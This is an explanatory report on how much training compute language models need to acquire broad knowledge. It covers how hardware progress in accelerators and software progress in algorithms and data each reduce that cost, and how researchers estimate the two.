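# Hardware and algorithmic progress in the compute AI systems need to acquire broad knowledge

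## What the compute for broad knowledge is, and what can reduce it

Large language models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train them to continue text, and in the process the networks acquire broad knowledge, meaning a wide range of facts and regularities about the world, from the melting points of metals to the plots of novels. Training takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Engineers measure it in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications, and the total is the model's training compute. Two kinds of progress make training cheaper. Better accelerators, the chips built for this arithmetic, lower the price of each operation. Better algorithms and training data reduce the number of operations needed for the same result. Researchers disagree about how much each has contributed and how much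 further progress is possible, sometimes by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten), partly because they count different things.

### How knowledge gets into the parameters

A network's parameters are its adjustable numbers, and they start out random. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, a program splits text into tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. At each position, the network takes in the preceding tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The program then computes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that did come next. With base-two logarithms, a probability of one half gives a loss of one bit, and a probability of one eighth gives a loss of three bits. The program works backwards through the network to find whether a slightly higher or lower value of each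 parameter would have reduced the loss, and adjusts the parameter slightly in that direction. It does this for trillions of tokens.

A network learns facts by predicting text, without anyone entering them. It continues "The capital of Mongolia is" more accurately if its parameters associate Mongolia with Ulaanbaatar, and each training document that mentions the two together adjusts the parameters slightly toward that association. A fact that appears only twice therefore gets far fewer of these adjustments than one that appears in thousands of documents.

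### Counting the operations

A rule of thumb gives the training compute C from two numbers, the parameters N and the tokens D:

C ≈ 6ND

The factor of six comes from the two passes through the network. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, or two FLOP. The backward pass takes about four FLOP, twice as many, because it computes corrections for both the parameters and the signals between layers. The rule leaves out some smaller computations, and the true count varies with implementation details, as *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) points out.

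The rule gives a close estimate for Apertus 70B, a Swiss model released with its data and code. The model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so C ≈ 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed count of 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, about 7% more.

In Apertus every token passes through every parameter. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which a small routing network sends each token through a few of many parallel blocks. For these models, N stands for the active parameters, the ones a given token uses. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, uses this convention in its table of compute estimates for open models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active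 for any one token. With 33 trillion training tokens, the formula gives about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the full parameter count would overstate the compute more than thirtyfold.

Developers also use compute after pretraining, when they train the model on example answers and often by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and an automatic check rewards the good ones. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts, for each token the model writes during reinforcement learning, one forward pass to produce it, another through a reference model, and a full training step. At two FLOP per parameter for a forward pass, the total is about 10N FLOP per token, compared with 6N in pretraining. Trial runs and failures add more. The logged training runs in *Apertus 1.5* (2026), on the successors to the Swiss models, took roughly 2 million accelerator-hours,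 while the whole project had an allocation of 9 million. Still, models pick up most of their factual knowledge in pretraining, so 6ND covers the compute that matters most for broad knowledge.

### The scaling law

Loss falls predictably as networks grow and read more. An early fit for language models, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), had the loss shrinking as a power of compute with an exponent of about 0.052. On that curve ten times the compute cuts the loss by only 11%. The formula most researchers now use comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), usually known as the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced:

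L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average loss per token. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the next word isn't always predictable. A/N^α is a penalty for the finite size of the network, and B/D^β is a penalty for the finite amount of text. Researchers find the constants E, A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to many training runs. More parameters shrink the first penalty and more text shrinks the second, both with diminishing returns, but having plenty of one can't fully make up for a shortage of the other.

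Estimating the constants requires runs across a broad range of model sizes and text lengths, as *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) stresses. The constants depend on the training method and the text used. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) applies the same formula to models that fill in masked text over several passes instead of writing from left to right. The best setup for these models uses 2.2 to 6.7 times as much text as the Chinchilla paper prescribes, with a correspondingly smaller network.

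Suppose now that a developer has a fixed amount of compute. Because C ≈ 6ND, a larger network has to read less text. Training is compute-optimal when the split between N and D gives the lowest loss for that C. Put D = C/(6N) into the formula, set the derivative to zero, and the condition is

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

which means that, at the optimum, one per cent more parameters would reduce the loss exactly as much as one per cent more text. The best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are about equal, a developer with a hundred times the compute should build a network ten times as large and give it ten times the text.

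This corrected existing practice in 2022, when laboratories had been building networks too large for the amount of text used to train them. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters, but under the fitted formula the best size for the same compute was 40 billion.

### Efficiency in compute, in data and in parameters

A learner is compute-efficient if it needs few FLOP to reach a given level of performance, data-efficient (or sample-efficient) if it needs little text, and parameter-efficient if it needs only a small network. A developer can trade one kind of efficiency for another.

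Under a scaling law with α = β = 1/3, which is roughly where published fits lie, halving the parameters of a compute-optimal model multiplies the size penalty by 2^(1/3), a 26% increase. To get back to the original loss, the text penalty has to fall by the same amount, which takes about 2.5 times the text and 23% more training compute. The smaller model then costs less to run. Doubling the parameters instead reaches the original loss with 57% of the text, but takes 14% more training compute. Extra parameters can replace only some of the text, because the text penalty remains however large the network gets.

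Developers often trade model size against training data. The table in *ÜberWeb* lists the same estimated training compute, 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, for two small open models, SmolLM3-3B and LFM-2.5-1.2B. SmolLM3-3B has 3 billion parameters and was trained on 11 trillion tokens, while LFM-2.5-1.2B has 1.17 billion parameters and was trained on 28 trillion. Calling a new method "more efficient" is therefore not very informative without saying which resource it saves (compute, parameters or data) and how its use of the other two changes.

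### What a run costs

The cost of a training run follows from an identity, with parallel forms for time and energy:

- cost = FLOP needed ÷ FLOP per dollar
- time = FLOP needed ÷ FLOP per second
- energy = FLOP needed ÷ FLOP per joule

*EngGPT2* (2026), the technical report on a model of that name, gives a training compute of 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP. Training took about 250,000 accelerator-hours at €2 each, so it cost about €500,000, or one euro per 1.1 × 10^17 FLOP. Hernández-Cano and colleagues put the training of Apertus 70B at about 90 days on 4,096 accelerators and 5 gigawatt-hours of energy. Dividing that model's training compute by the time and energy gives about 8.7 × 10^17 FLOP per second across all the accelerators and 3.7 × 10^11 FLOP per joule.

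Hardware progress changes the quantities in the denominator, while progress in algorithms and data reduces the FLOP needed. A training method that needed half the operations would have halved the cost of training EngGPT2 to €250,000. Accelerators that delivered twice the compute per euro would have saved the same amount, but the run would still have taken 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP. Both together would have cut the cost to €125,000. The two kinds of progress multiply, so the cost alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

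Some improvements are hard to classify as hardware or algorithmic progress. Low-precision arithmetic, which uses fewer digits per number, depends partly on how developers write the training program, but it belongs with hardware because it lets a chip do more operations per second. Engineers raise utilisation, the share of a chip's peak rate that is achieved, by writing better code, but this also belongs with hardware because the number of operations doesn't change. EngGPT2's accelerators averaged about 21% of their peak rate and reached 31% in the best stretches. At 31% throughout, the same FLOP would have cost about €340,000.

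A better chip doesn't change how much compute a given piece of knowledge requires. It can make a larger training run affordable, though, and developers have mostly used their savings for larger runs. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, updated in November 2026, shows chip performance per dollar growing by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023, while the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs have grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year. Since 3.5 × 1.49 is about 5.2, higher spending and cheaper chips together roughly account for the growth in compute, and spending accounts for most of it.

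### Compute multipliers and effective compute

Software progress is any reduction in the training compute needed for a given capability. It includes algorithmic progress (changes to the model and the training method) and data improvement (selecting, cleaning, adding or generating text). Many papers use "algorithmic progress" for all software progress. According to a post in Epoch AI's Gradient Updates newsletter, this is probably a misnomer because better data may account for most of the reduction.

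The usual measure of an improvement is its compute multiplier, the factor by which it reduces the compute needed for the same result. The Chinchilla paper's correction is a clear example because it changed only the split between parameters and text. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, calculated that it reduces the compute needed by a factor of two to four at the scale of the largest models of the time. If the multiplier is three, a training run of 10^24 FLOP under the new rule does as well as one of 3 × 10^24 FLOP under the old rule. The larger figure is the run's effective compute, which is its training compute times all the multipliers gained since some reference date.

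Ho and colleagues also split effective compute into effective parameters and effective data, the N and D that an older method would have needed to reach the same loss. Because C ≈ 6ND, the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of their growth rates. If effective parameters doubled every 30 months and effective data every 15 months, effective compute would double every 10 months.

Two problems complicate much of the evidence. First, a multiplier can vary with scale. The saving from the Chinchilla rule depends on the size of the model, and some improvements are scale-dependent, with a multiplier that grows as developers use more compute. A laboratory that only buys more chips will then appear to have made software progress as well. Second, some reported savings leave out compute that was used earlier. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one, called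 the teacher. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher. A true multiplier should also help developers surpass the teacher with the same compute, which distillation would not have done. Apertus 1.5 is a milder case. Its logged training runs used about 1.1 gigawatt-hours, compared with 5 for the original, because they started from parameters that had already been trained.

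### Yardsticks for knowledge

Every multiplier requires a way to tell when two models are equally good. Prediction loss is the easiest measure to compute and the smoothest, and the scaling law uses it. But it is an average over all tokens, and most tokens depend on grammar, style and common knowledge. A model can therefore not know many rare facts and still have only a slightly higher loss.

Knowledge tests measure what a model knows through direct questions. MMLU-Pro contains multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, which a model can sometimes answer by reasoning or elimination. SimpleQA-Verified consists of short factual questions with one right answer, which the model has to remember. Composite indices combine many tests into one scale. Epoch AI's dashboard shows that the best models have gained 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index since the first reasoning models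 appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, so the faster rise doesn't necessarily mean that models know more.

DeepSeek tested three of its models before any fine-tuning, and the results show how far the measures can diverge. The newest model comes from *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). BBH is a collection of reasoning problems, and the compute figures are estimates from the 6ND formula (6 × active parameters × training tokens).

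| | V4-Flash | V4-Pro | V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion | 552 billion |
| Active parameters | 13 billion | 49 billion | 16 billion |
| Tokens | 32 trillion | 33 trillion | 45 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 2.5 × 10^24 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 4.3 × 10^24 |
| BBH | 86.9 | 87.5 | 86.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 68.3 | 73.5 | 74.1 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 30.1 | 55.2 | 42.3 |

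V4-Pro is larger than V4-Flash but was trained on almost the same amount of text. It scores less than a point higher on reasoning and 25 points higher on recall of facts. With V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek tried to get the benefit of V4-Pro's extra parameters from more and better text instead (the model also has a separate lookup memory of 196 billion parameters, which the table leaves out). V4.1-Flash has a lower prediction loss than V4-Pro on internal documents, code and academic material that DeepSeek held back from training, and it used less than half the compute, so its compute multiplier seems to be above two. MMLU-Pro gives a similar result. On SimpleQA-Verified, however, V4.1-Flash scores 13 points below V4-Pro, so that comparison gives no multiplier. A saving measured by loss may therefore overstate how much compute a developer saves on rare facts.

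The measure used also affects which network size is compute-optimal. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) trained models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets and estimated the best size separately for knowledge questions and for code. The best networks for knowledge questions were larger, while those for code were trained on more text. A difference remained when the researchers matched the share of relevant training data, and they suspect that facts compress less well than code. Depending on the text used to measure loss, the best parameter count changed by more than 30% at the smallest budget and by more than 10% at the three largest. This shift shrank as budgets grew, and the largest budget, 3 × 10^21 FLOP, was about three thousand times smaller than V4-Pro's. Still, the gap between V4-Flash and V4-Pro suggests that learning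 facts continues to require more parameters at full scale.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Researchers can calculate the cost of an operation from records of accelerators and their prices, but not how many operations a model needs. To estimate that number, some researchers fit statistical models to published results. These models cover a decade or more of real systems, but they depend on an assumed formula for progress and cannot easily separate the effect of better text from that of better algorithms. A case study can show how much of a single fall in cost came from chips and how much from software, but only for that case. Controlled experiments come closest to isolating causes because researchers retrain old and new designs side by side, though mostly at scales far below commercial ones. Other experiments test data efficiency and parameter efficiency separately, the first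 by limiting the training text and the second by measuring how many bits of factual knowledge a parameter can hold.

Physical theory can be used to estimate the maximum FLOP per joule, but not how many FLOP learning takes. People show that it is possible to learn from far less text than AI systems use, although children also learn from sight, touch and conversation, and start with a brain shaped by evolution. Forecasts combine several of these sources of evidence, so errors in each source carry over into the forecast.

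## Accelerator records: what hardware has delivered

Chip companies publish their accelerators' speeds, and analysts know roughly what buyers pay. Epoch AI keeps a database of more than 180 accelerators. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) compiles figures for 102 data-centre chips that Nvidia, the market leader, released between 2007 and 2025. Estimates of annual growth in computing per dollar range from about 30% to 49%, mainly because analysts count different chips, prices and kinds of operation.

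### Price-performance

The most recent of these estimates is also the highest. Epoch AI's dashboard gives a fitted trend of 49% a year in price-performance, the computing rate bought per dollar, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. For each quarter from early 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI added up the peak performance of the accelerators sold, across 24 models, and divided it by what buyers spent on them in constant 2025 dollars. The interval is wide because the series covers only twelve quarters and one big change of generation. Price-performance grew just 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Comparing only the first and last quarters would give growth of about 40% a year.

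A longer comparison, over nine years, gives the same rate of 49% a year. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip that reached buyers in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after adjusting for inflation. It has roughly 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance.

Performance here means bit-operations per second, which is the peak number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number the chip works on. A chip that can do 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 2,000 trillion 8-bit ones, scores 16,000 trillion either way. The unit makes chips built for different number formats comparable.

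Older estimates of growth in performance per dollar are lower. Epoch AI found that 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (33% a year) across 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021. For 26 models commonly used in machine-learning research, it doubled every 2.07 years (40% a year), though the difference could be due to chance. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gives a lower figure for leading data-centre chips.

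The unit explains only part of the gap. The 2006–2021 study fitted a line through chips by release date and gave every chip equal weight, while the new series weights each chip by spending, so rapid adoption of a new generation affects it strongly. Rahman's figure also includes each chip's share of an eight-chip server, as Epoch AI explains, while the new one covers only the accelerator. Google and Amazon design chips for their own use, and the new series prices these at what the companies pay to have them made, without the margin that Nvidia's customers pay. This is partly why Google's TPU v6e has almost six times the price-performance of Nvidia's H100. The treatment of inflation also makes a small difference, as growth since 2023 is 45% in current dollars.

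Del Sozzo and colleagues, also using current dollars, found an improvement of 41% a year for 16-bit arithmetic from 2007 to 2025. These longer records are probably a safer guide to the long-run rate than three years dominated by the arrival of Blackwell.

### Speed and energy use

Estimates of raw speed vary even more. *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024) found that peak 16-bit performance rose by 36% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues found 62%, but they combined ordinary 16-bit arithmetic with the much faster matrix-multiply units that Nvidia introduced in 2017, and used the 32-bit rate for chips released before 2016, which had no 16-bit hardware. Their trend therefore includes the large gains from switching to narrower numbers and to matrix units, which Rahman counted separately from the 36%. Epoch AI's *What you need to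 know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, gives a factor of 1.6 a year since 2015, close to the higher estimate. Chip prices in Del Sozzo and colleagues' data rose by about 15% a year, so speed per dollar rose by 41% a year rather than 62%.

Rahman (2024), in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, reported that energy efficiency doubled every two years. The November 2026 overview also gives 40% a year, but its doubling time of 2.7 years implies 29%. In its example, Nvidia's B200 (2024) does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 (2020), which implies 32% a year. Recent progress may therefore be somewhat slower than 40% a year, even though chips are still well short of the physical limit on efficiency.

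Power use per chip has still risen, because speed has increased more than energy efficiency. Nvidia's top data-centre chip drew 171 watts in 2007 and 1,100 in 2025.

### Where the gains came from

*DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024), by Nvidia's chief scientist, found that the peak rate at which one chip can run a trained network grew about 5,000-fold from the K20X of 2012 to the B200 of 2024, and broke that growth into factors. These factors multiply, so it helps to count them in doublings.

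| Source of the gain | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower number formats (32-bit to 4-bit) | 32 | 5 |
| Complex instructions, mainly matrix multiplication | 12.5 | 3.6 |
| Better manufacturing processes | 3 | 1.6 |
| Larger chips | 2 | 1 |
| Skipping zeros (sparsity) | 2 | 1 |

Better manufacturing, the usual explanation for faster computers, contributed only a factor of three. Larger chips also doubled the number of transistors, and the B200 is two chips of the largest printable size, joined to work as one.

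Matrix units save energy that older designs used on overhead. When a chip performs a single 16-bit multiply-and-add, fetching and decoding the instruction and its inputs takes about twenty times as much energy as the arithmetic. One matrix instruction covers many multiplications, so the overhead falls to about a fifth of the energy used for arithmetic.

Numbers with fewer bits help because a multiplier circuit shrinks faster than the numbers it handles. On an older manufacturing process, multiplying two 32-bit integers took 3.1 picojoules and multiplying two 8-bit integers took 0.2 (Dally, 2023, *Hardware for Deep Learning*). More of the smaller circuits fit on a chip, and each number takes up less memory.

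Developers training a model can't use all of this. The gain from sparsity requires at least two of every four numbers to be zero. Developers can arrange this in a finished network, but it doesn't normally hold during training. Without sparsity and narrower formats, the remaining factors multiply to 75, or about 43% a year over the twelve years, compared with a doubling every year for all the factors together. The five doublings from narrower formats can't happen again, because going from 4 bits to one bit takes only two halvings. Epoch AI considers most of the easy gains from precision already captured.

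### Training with narrow numbers

A number in the standard 4-bit floating-point format can take only 15 values: zero, and plus or minus 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Training adjusts parameters by tiny amounts, many of which would round to zero, and a small bias in the rounding can build up over a long run. A chip that supports 4-bit arithmetic is therefore not much use for training without a method that handles these rounding errors.

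Nvidia published one such method in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025). Every 16 numbers share a scale factor, so a group of small values can use the full 4-bit range. A random transformation spreads unusually large values over their neighbours. The program rounds the corrections from the backward pass up or down at random, with odds that keep the average right, so 0.1 becomes 0.5 one time in five and zero otherwise. Linear layers do most of the network's multiplication, and about 15% of them stay at higher precision, as does the master copy of the parameters. Training broke down when Nvidia put every linear layer into 4 bits.

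Nvidia used this method to train a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. The model's loss stayed within 1% of that of an 8-bit version for most of the run and ended slightly more than 1.5% higher. The two versions scored almost the same on MMLU-Pro, 62.58 and 62.62.

A year later the problem was still only partly solved. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) combined the best parts of several methods, but an 8-billion-parameter model still became unstable after 300 billion tokens when all its linear layers used 4 bits. With the last 15% of layers kept at 16 bits, a 30-billion-parameter model completed training on a trillion tokens with a loss about 0.8% higher than with full 16-bit training. Short trials did not reliably show which method was best, because the ranking did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens.

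On Nvidia's GB200, 4-bit arithmetic runs four times as fast as 16-bit at peak. If 15% of the arithmetic stays at 16 bits, the overall speed-up is 1/(0.15 + 0.85/4), or about 2.8. Making up a 0.8% higher loss takes about 17% more compute under the early scaling law, in which loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.052. That leaves a gain of roughly 2.4 times, before any slowdowns from memory or communication.

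### Counting the same gain twice

Each narrower number format needed both new circuits and new training methods, so the same gain can be counted as both hardware and algorithmic progress. Suppose a laboratory switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training on the same chips and halves its training time. An analyst who records each chip's speed in its fastest format has already counted the doubling in speed as hardware progress. Another analyst, who compares training times before and after the switch, counts it as algorithmic progress. Multiplying the two estimates gives a fourfold gain, when the actual gain was twofold.

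The number format changes the record a great deal. The table compares the GB300 with the P100, which performed 21 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The GB300's speeds are those that Del Sozzo and colleagues list for the B300, the accelerator inside it, and the price ratio of 5.5 comes from Epoch AI. The B300's 16-bit speed is half its 8-bit speed.

| Format on the GB300 | Trillion operations per second | Speed, P100 = 1 | Speed per dollar, P100 = 1 | Growth per dollar a year |
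|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2,250 | 106 | 19 | 39% |
| 8-bit | 4,500 | 212 | 39 | 50% |
| 4-bit | 14,000 | 660 | 120 | 70% |

Counting bit-operations removes most of this inflation, but some remains because the GB300 is unusually fast at 4 bits. Its bit-operation rate is about 106 times the P100's at 16 or 8 bits and about 165 times at 4 bits, so the factor of 200 seems to be based on the 4-bit rate. Similarly, Epoch AI's overview puts the H100 at seventeen times the P100's computation per dollar for six times the price, which implies that it is about a hundred times as fast. At 16 bits the H100 is less than fifty times as fast, so the gain per dollar is about eightfold.

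Analysts can also miss a saving altogether. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit training usually leaves a chip's bit-operations unchanged, and the number of FLOP stays the same, so the saving doesn't appear when a bit-operation trend for hardware is combined with a FLOP-based estimate for software. Analysts can count the saving once by measuring chip speed in the format that developers used for training.

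### Peak rates and real training

A peak rate assumes that a chip's arithmetic units never wait for data. An H100 can do about 10^15 16-bit operations per second but read only 3.4 × 10^12 bytes per second from its main memory, so it has to do roughly 300 operations per byte to keep those units busy. This imbalance is growing, as Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth grew by 23% a year while 16-bit speed grew by 62%. Memory bandwidth limits pretraining less than it limits a finished model writing text for a single user, because in pretraining a chip can load a parameter once and apply it to thousands of tokens.

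Moving data between chips is slower still. An H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes per second with other chips in its server, a quarter of its memory bandwidth. Over the network connection that Dally describes, it can exchange about 50 gigabytes per second with chips in other servers. Large training runs spread one model over thousands of chips, which have to combine their results at every step. Time spent waiting for memory and for other chips is a large part of why utilisation falls so far below 100%, as it did for EngGPT2, which averaged 21%.

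Chip records overstate the growth in real speed only if utilisation has fallen. If developers had reached 30% of the peak rate in both 2016 and 2025, real speed would have grown exactly as fast as peak speed. Epoch AI found that utilisation rose slightly, by a factor of 1.1 a year (90% interval 1.0 to 1.2), though this estimate is based on only 22 models. Records of peak rates also leave out gains from better software. In the MLPerf training benchmarks, Nvidia's engineers used software improvements to speed up the A100 by as much as 2.5 times in two and a half years.

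Peak rates have recently understated progress in running models. A November 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *AI chips* accounted for memory and chip-to-chip links and found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

### More operations

Most of the fivefold yearly growth in training compute has come from using more chips for longer. Epoch AI split the growth for leading models since 2018 into three trends: chip speed rose by a factor of 1.41 a year, the number of chips per training run by 1.69, and the length of a run by 1.53. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips account for a little over a quarter of the total. Developers paid more for each faster chip, so not all of that share was a saving.

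Rahman reports in *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* that Google trained a network on 800 GPUs in 2016, and that Meta used 16,384 H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024.

Longer runs can't keep contributing like this. Epoch AI estimates that training for more than about nine months makes little economic sense, and that on current trends the longest runs will reach this limit around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). Once runs stop getting longer, the compute used in the largest ones could keep growing fivefold a year only if they took an ever larger share of the world's new chips. The total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI.

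### Knowledge per operation

Chip records don't capture changes in how many operations it takes to learn a fact. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives some idea of how much that matters. It found that the price of reaching a given score on benchmarks, including tests of knowledge, fell by a factor of five to ten a year. Chips getting cheaper by a factor of 1.49 a year would explain between a sixth and a quarter of that decline on a logarithmic scale. But these are prices for running models, and they also reflect competition between sellers, so the rest of the decline doesn't measure software progress in training.

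It is also unclear whether an operation in a narrow format helps a model learn facts as much as one in a wide format. Nvidia's published scores for its 4-bit model cover reasoning, mathematics, code and multiple-choice knowledge, but not direct recall of rare facts. DeepSeek's V4-Flash and V4-Pro differed most on that kind of recall.

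## Statistical estimates from published models

Researchers can estimate the pace of software progress from the training compute, release dates and scores of published models. Most estimates of the annual factor lie between 3 and 20, meaning that a year later the same score takes between a third and a twentieth of the compute. The error ranges are far wider, and Epoch AI puts their outer limits at factors of 1.1 and 300 a year.

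Researchers estimate this factor from the records in two ways. In the least-compute method, they choose a score and track how the least compute any model has needed to reach it has changed over time. In the time-term method, they fit one formula to all the models, treating compute and release date as separate causes of better scores.

### Following the least compute

An analyst using the least-compute method chooses a score, lists the models that reach it in order of release, and keeps only those that used less compute than every earlier model on the list. The analyst then fits a straight line to the logarithm of their compute over time to estimate the factor by which the compute needed to reach that score falls each year.

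The best-known early example comes from image recognition. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) compared how much training compute different networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the test images. Hernandez and Brown retrained later designs, mostly from public code, and multiplied the FLOP per image by the number of images each network processed before it reached that accuracy. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the compute required halved every 16 months, or fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

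EfficientNet-b0 needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images, and each pass took half the operations. GoogLeNet, an earlier design, needed 11 times fewer passes, but each one took 2.6 times as many operations, so it reduced total compute only about fourfold.

The factor of 44 depends on arbitrary choices. AlexNet was trained for 90 passes, but it had almost reached its final accuracy after 62. If training had stopped there, the measured gain would have been a factor of 30. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule by which training steps shrink, which alone often raised the measured efficiency of the newer networks by a factor of two to four.

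Ho and colleagues applied the least-compute method to language models in an appendix to their 2024 paper. The compute needed to match the prediction loss of Megatron-LM halved every 14.9 months, compared with every 5.9 months for GPT-2 and 6.9 for Gopher. These rates are equivalent to annual reductions by factors of 1.7, 4.1 and 3.3, so the estimate depends heavily on the choice of target model.

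*Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out that algorithmic progress can be measured in two directions. One measure is how much less compute the methods of 2024 need to match a model from 2020, and the other is how much more compute the methods of 2020 would need to match a model from 2024. The two agree only if better methods reduce compute by the same factor at every scale. The least-compute method can estimate only the first, because hardly anyone trains old designs at today's scale.

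### Adding time to the scaling law

The time-term method starts from the Chinchilla scaling law. Ho and colleagues assumed that effective parameters and effective data, the amounts an older method would have needed, both grow exponentially over time. Their preferred version also drops the constant E, the loss of a perfect predictor, because the data did not pin it down:

L = A/(N × e^(g_N t))^α + B/(D × e^(g_D t))^β

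Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g_N and g_D are the annual growth rates of effective parameters and effective data. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using the models' loss on three standard text collections, two of them from Wikipedia.

The central estimates of the exponents are α = 0.068 and β = 0.040. With N and D held constant, the size penalty shrinks by an estimated 0.4% a year and the text penalty by 3.6%. Dividing each rate by its exponent gives g_N = 0.004/0.068 ≈ 0.06 and g_D = 0.036/0.040 = 0.90. Because C ≈ 6ND, the two growth rates add up to 0.96 a year. Effective compute therefore grows by a factor of e^0.96 ≈ 2.6 a year, and the compute needed for a given loss halves in ln 2/0.96 ≈ 0.72 years, or a little under nine months.

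Ho and colleagues' main estimate, a median that allows for uncertainty in the fit, is that required compute halves every 8.4 months, which other researchers usually round to a factor of three a year. The original 95% interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a factor of 6.3 to 1.8 a year. After a data update, the conference abstract gave a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, or a factor of 64 to 1.5 a year, with much the same central value.

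The interval is wide partly because the method divides one small, uncertain number by another. If β were 0.05 instead of 0.04, g_D would fall from 0.90 to 0.72. The fit also gives little evidence about whether effective parameters or effective data grew faster, because neither growth rate differs reliably from zero and only their sum is reasonably stable. The method cannot separate gains from better text from gains from better use of the same text, so the result covers software progress as a whole, although the paper calls it algorithmic progress.

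The same paper extrapolates a much-quoted 22,000-fold total reduction in required compute between 2014 and 2023. Ten years of halving every 8.4 months gives about 20,000, but the ends of the original interval for the halving time would give roughly 340 and 100 million. Ho and colleagues did not observe even a 10,000-fold gain between any two models in their data. This is unsurprising, because researchers in 2014 did not train language models with enough compute for later models to undercut them by that much. Training compute grew about a millionfold over the period, so even on the 22,000 figure, software accounts for only a little over a third of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale.

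The transformer, introduced in 2017 and now the standard architecture for language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7. This reduction is equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

Erdil and Besiroglu had earlier used the time-term method on image classifiers, and Epoch AI's *Revisiting Algorithmic Progress* summarises the results. Better algorithms and more compute each explained about 45% of the improvement, and more data explained the remaining 10%. Compute needs halved every nine months, compared with 16 months in Hernandez and Brown's study of the same field. The choice of method and data can therefore change the estimated rate of progress from a factor of 2.5 a year to 1.7.

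### Estimates from benchmark scores

Ho and colleagues' data end in 2023 and cover only text prediction. Later researchers have used benchmark scores, which also reflect improvements in post-training. Any single benchmark is too hard for early models and too easy for later ones, so comparisons over long periods require putting scores from different benchmarks on a common scale.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) built a common scale from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their formula gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and the expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as capability increases relative to difficulty. They then assumed that capability equals k times the logarithm of training compute, plus a term b for software quality. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within the same family,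 where methods and data are the same. Across three generations of Meta's Llama models, k averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Matching that rise with compute alone would require multiplying training compute by e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6 each year.

This result depends heavily on k, which comes from only twelve models. If extra compute adds little capability, the formula attributes more of the observed gains to software. The slope from Llama 2 gives a factor of 4 a year, and the slope from Llama 3.1 gives 20. With the uncertainty in each, the range is 1 to 50. In the same paper, estimating k from all the models together gives 2.7 to 3.5, an ordinary regression on compute and date gives 20, and the least-compute method gives a median of 10, with results from 2 to 400.

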